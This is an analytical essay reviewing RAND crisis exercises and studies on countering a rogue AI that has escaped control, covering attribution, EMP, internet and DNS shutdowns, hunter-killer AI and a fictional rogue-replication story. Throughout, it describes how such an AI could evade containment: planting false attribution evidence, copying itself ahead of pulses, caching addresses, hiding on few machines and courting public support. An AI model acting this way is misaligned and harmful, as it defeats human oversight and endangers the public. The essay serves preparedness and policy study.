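*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Of the fifty participants, seventeen were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Officials filled every seat in one run and only one in another. For two hours the players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of top officials who advise the president in a crisis.

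In the first half of the exercise, participants learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

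The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would be harmful. A rogue AI could encourage that mistake by leaving evidence that pointed to a foreign state.

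A week of uncertainty is realistic. OpenAI took about that long to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Some steps made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating data centres would probably work best against a large model, which can run in few other places.

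### What the players lacked

In every run, the players wanted to switch off the infected machines without switching off everything else. They didn't know which machines were in use across the country, which were most at risk, or whether anyone could coordinate such a shutdown. Private companies, some of them foreign, build and operate most of these systems. Some players suggested building physical off switches into them, since an AI that controlled a robot might ignore a command sent over the network. The players also had no list of infrastructure to unplug first, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors, which covers much of the economy.

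The government also lacked people who could quickly take apart an unfamiliar AI to work out what it was and who had made it. Most people with those skills work for AI companies. The players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to organise a response.

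Many of these gaps are ordinary failures of preparation, which governments could fix without any breakthrough in AI. Another gap, identified in RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, is that the safety frameworks AI companies publish contain no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The players in Robot Insurgency didn't have to decide whether there was an emergency, because people had already died. A real crisis might start with odd bills at a cloud company, and nobody would have clear authority to shut anything down.

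Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was behind the attack. Their view is less informative than it sounds, because they knew from the scenario that the agents had already spread across the world.

### Electromagnetic pulse

The players' ideas for striking back ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines whether such weapons, a global internet shutdown, or AI tools sent to fight the rogue AI would work. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who also worked on the exercise, chose options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to use alone at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. He assumes an AI that threatens humanity or the survival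 of the American government and can keep going without human maintenance, which no existing AI can do.

A nuclear warhead that explodes at the edge of space sends out an electromagnetic pulse. The fastest part of the pulse induces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. Its field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, so even a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components connected to it, and longer wires pick up more. A slower part of the pulse can damage the power grid.

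The only way to find out how many computers such a pulse would disable is to set one off. Whether a device fails depends on how it is built, which way its wires point, what they connect to and what surrounds it. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, and concrete and brick also weaken it. Vermeer suspects that large data centres would be well shielded. The pulse might therefore destroy many home computers and spare the machines best suited to running a powerful AI, although those machines would still need electricity from a damaged grid.

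Each explosion would produce a field above 75% of its maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. At that strength, covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Larger warheads would hardly help, because the field stops getting stronger above a certain yield. The attackers would also have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover, and nobody knows how long. An AI that recognised the first explosion could use that time to send copies of itself to places the pulse had not yet reached.

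The attack would cripple the power, communications and computing that people would need to keep fighting the AI. It might also start a nuclear war, because other nuclear powers could not tell it from a first strike. A stored copy of the weights in a shielded building would survive. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If defenders know where the AI is running, they can cut the power there instead.

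### Shutting down the internet

One way to shut down the internet could be through its routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 networks, which send one another announcements of the addresses they can reach. If the companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those companies are outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change.

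The United States has more influence over the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks the domain name system may be the more practical target. If the root servers went down, other computers would keep using stored copies of their information for a while, but most lookups would probably fail after about a day. The AI might not be affected, however, because it could keep a list of numerical addresses, as machines infected with Sality did.

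Governments could also cut physical connections. Networks connect to one another at more than a thousand exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible to achieve in a useful time, because satellites, smaller exchanges and private lines would remain.

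Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Defenders would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise the search without the internet. In the simple growth model, a shutdown lowers the spread rate, but it also lowers the removal rate, because defenders use the same network to detect copies and warn owners. If both rates fell to zero, the number of copies would stay the same until the connections came back, then start growing again. A shutdown would therefore be useful mainly if defenders had something specific to do in the meantime, such as sending inspectors to every large data centre.

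The shutdown would also affect some kinds of rogue AI much more than others. It would completely stop the weakest kinds. An AI split across television boxes in different homes could no longer run, and agents that use a model on a company's servers would lose contact with it. But a stronger rogue, with a copy on a single eight-chip server, could keep running through the shutdown for as long as it had power, although it could no longer earn money or attack anyone over the network.

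Shutting down the internet would do people enormous harm, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, factories and armed forces all depend on it to some extent. Vermeer expects massive economic harm if nobody has prepared these services to work without it, and the harm would grow each day.

### Sending AI after AI

One of the two kinds of AI tool Vermeer considers is "digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to break into computers and change themselves quickly enough to keep the AI from deleting them. They might have an off switch for use after the crisis, but the AI could find it and use it first.

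Like securing vulnerable machines, digital vermin would leave the AI fewer computers to run on, but they would slow down a hospital's computers as readily as the AI's.

The other tool is a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread through the same machines as the rogue AI and delete it. It would have to match an opponent that adapts while staying under human control. Vermeer worries that these requirements conflict, since a hunter that has to obey restrictions may lose to a rogue that has none. But he thinks the hunter's better access to hardware might make up for this, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal or rent its machines.

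He judges AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. They have become less speculative since he wrote in November 2025, because Guan and colleagues' worm shows that self-spreading software that adapts its attacks now exists. The restrictions are still a serious problem. An AI that hunted the rogue one would have to break into millions of innocent people's computers, in countries that had not agreed to it. Nobody could test everything it might do, whereas the German police who removed Emotet used one simple command that they could test. If the hunter escaped control, it would be a second rogue AI, with better hardware than the first.

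Vermeer suggests combining the options in layers. AI tools might go first, because they need the network to reach their targets. An internet shutdown could follow to keep any surviving copies from spreading, with the pulse as a last resort. He concludes that existing tools probably would not work reliably against an AI that had spread worldwide, so preventing that situation matters most.

This pessimistic conclusion covers only what one country could do to the whole world without warning. Vermeer himself thinks that countries and companies could respond locally and quickly, with less damage, if they planned in advance. The botnet cases also support local measures more than any others. Police ended GameOver Zeus by preparing for a long time and then acting with many partners at once.

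### Unplugging everything and still losing

The exercise that David Krueger described was held in Washington, D.C. and started from the scenario *AI 2027*. The other players included well-known thinkers on AI and senior figures from government. The AI went rogue so openly that nobody could doubt it, and the players agreed to shut down AI internationally and unplug all the servers. Doing this thoroughly took a few months. By then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players considered the game lost.

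The participants did not play out the AI's victory. When they discussed their position at the end, most agreed that a superintelligence would probably find some way to expand, whether by hacking, manipulating people, or using a method nobody had thought of. The exercise therefore shows that informed people found this outcome believable, but not how the AI would have done it or whether it would have succeeded.

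Krueger thinks the answer depends on whether the surviving AI faces only humans or other AIs as well. If it faced only humans, he thinks it could wait, turn them against one another, or build up its technology at a secret base. It would have a harder time against other AIs, but the players had switched those off.

The shutdown may have left a hidden AI on a few computers with most of the AI hardware still running, when before it would have had a negligible share. By unplugging everything, the players gave up humanity's greatest advantage over such an AI, which was having far more hardware. They could have kept some systems running, but only if they had any they trusted.

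The researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is that people who control most of the world's resources, and have AIs that reliably serve them, can copy any strategy a rogue AI uses and so keep roughly their share of influence over the future. If the rogue AI had 1% of the resources, people could in effect divide their 99% into 99 equal shares and use each one the way the rogue AI uses its own. Even a rogue population earning $200 million a year would have far less than 1% of the world's AI chips, so on this view a lone surviving rogue AI should stay small.

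Krueger doubts that this is much comfort. The assumption requires AIs that people can rely on, and he thinks nobody knows how to build them. If people limited their AIs to simple, predictable orders, a faster opponent might win. If they handed the whole war effort to AIs, they would give up the power they were fighting to keep, and they might have to keep building stronger AIs indefinitely in case a rogue one was still hiding.

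The assumption also has a limit that matters for small populations. People have to protect themselves, while a rogue AI may not care who gets hurt. If it released a dangerous virus, people would gain nothing by copying the strategy, and a great many could die even if people still had nearly all the computers.

Krueger wrote in an online discussion that people can't stop a rogue AI already on the loose from improving itself or taking over unless they track down or contain all the copies. His answer, in *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), is a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, enforced by controlling or eliminating the chips it needs. He founded a nonprofit, Evitable, that campaigns for this. Fewer advanced chips would also leave an escaped AI with fewer places to run, but the measure would do much more good before an escape than after one, when defenders would need the chips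 too.

His argument is strongest if a superintelligence can run on a few ordinary computers, as the exercise assumed. If it needed even a few hundred data-centre chips, somebody would have to keep powering them and ignore the hunt for months after the world had unplugged everything else.

### Living with the rogues

In Ånestrand's "rogue replication" story, governments never attempt a full shutdown. They choose to suppress the rogue AIs, and the story gives reasons why they can't eliminate them.

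In November 2026, 70% of its roughly 100,000 rogue copies are trying to make money, and many send some of it to the people who released them. Another 20% are fighting cyberwars for states. About 7% have miscellaneous goals, some of them kind, and 3% want to cause destruction. Governments concentrate on that last group and keep it small, but they can't eliminate it because copies from the other groups keep changing their goals and joining it.

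The rogue AI population has grown to about a million by early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of the year, despite new laws requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. Some of those companies earn a lot from rogue customers and oppose the checks. Someone at one provider notices a powerful stolen model running on its machines. Reporting it would probably mean losing the machines without compensation, so this person copies the weights and sells access to them. Some countries welcome the rogues as cheap labour. In this story, the hunt fails mostly because people have reasons to protect the AIs, which is also how guerrillas usually survive.

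In a reply to a reader, Ånestrand says the model is too large for the number of copies to exceed a few million. The governments eventually introduce secure hardware meant to keep rogue AIs from getting any computing power, an approach closer to Chiang Kai-shek's blockhouses than to hunting the copies down.

In the story, 100,000 rogue copies would be running by now. Open-weight models that can install other models on new machines did appear in 2026, about when they do in the story, but nobody has reported the explosive growth that follows there. The numbers in a work of fiction are not evidence, though fiction can illustrate incentives that a technical study would miss, such as the cloud provider's.

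### What an exercise can test

In each of these cases, the designers chose the most important fact, which is how capable the AI is. Smith and colleagues say they decided to emphasise the loss of control over AI. In their exercise, nobody played the AI, which followed a script, and the bad news in the second half arrived whatever the players had done in the first. A group that had isolated every suspicious data centre on day one would still have learned a week later that the agents were everywhere. The four runs therefore can't show whether early action works.

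The exercises are better evidence about how people respond. Four groups with different backgrounds each split over the same problem of attribution and asked for a targeted shutdown that the government could not carry out. Designers can't easily script that result. It would be stronger evidence if the groups had not all received nearly the same briefing, which may have steered them towards the same questions.

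Exercises are less reliable for predicting whether governments would accept the damage from drastic action. Players in a game that ends the same day can unplug the world's servers without living with the consequences. Even so, the players in Smith and colleagues' exercise hesitated. They knew their emergency measures would hurt the economy and society, and they asked for damage estimates that nobody could give them. A real president would face the same question with less certainty about the threat, and people would start losing money within minutes of the order.

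RAND plans to run the exercise again and give the players some of the things they lacked, such as quick attribution. Comparing the results would show which of these change decisions. It would be even more useful to have a team of experts, or an AI, play the rogue and respond to the players' moves, with fixed limits on the rogue's hardware and money.

### Harming the people you protect

A government that doesn't know which servers a rogue AI is using has to switch off everybody's, much as an army that can't tell guerrillas from villagers may end up punishing the whole village. The less the government knows, the more harm it does. If it can identify the AI's servers, it can switch off only those, and hardly anyone else will notice. This is why the players in all four runs asked for targeted shutdowns, and why Vermeer prefers cutting the power to a known site over a pulse that hits a continent.

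Deleting copies of an AI creates no new enemies, but cutting off a city's internet angers the people whose cooperation the shutdown needs. Some would reconnect through satellites or private lines because their business or a relative's medical treatment depended on it. Others might go too far in helping. In two of the runs, players discussed what to ask of the public but did not agree. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

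A long shutdown could win a rogue AI some public support it would otherwise lack. If the government had cut off a town's hospital and payments, and the AI offered to restore them in return for electricity and computers to run on, some people would probably accept.
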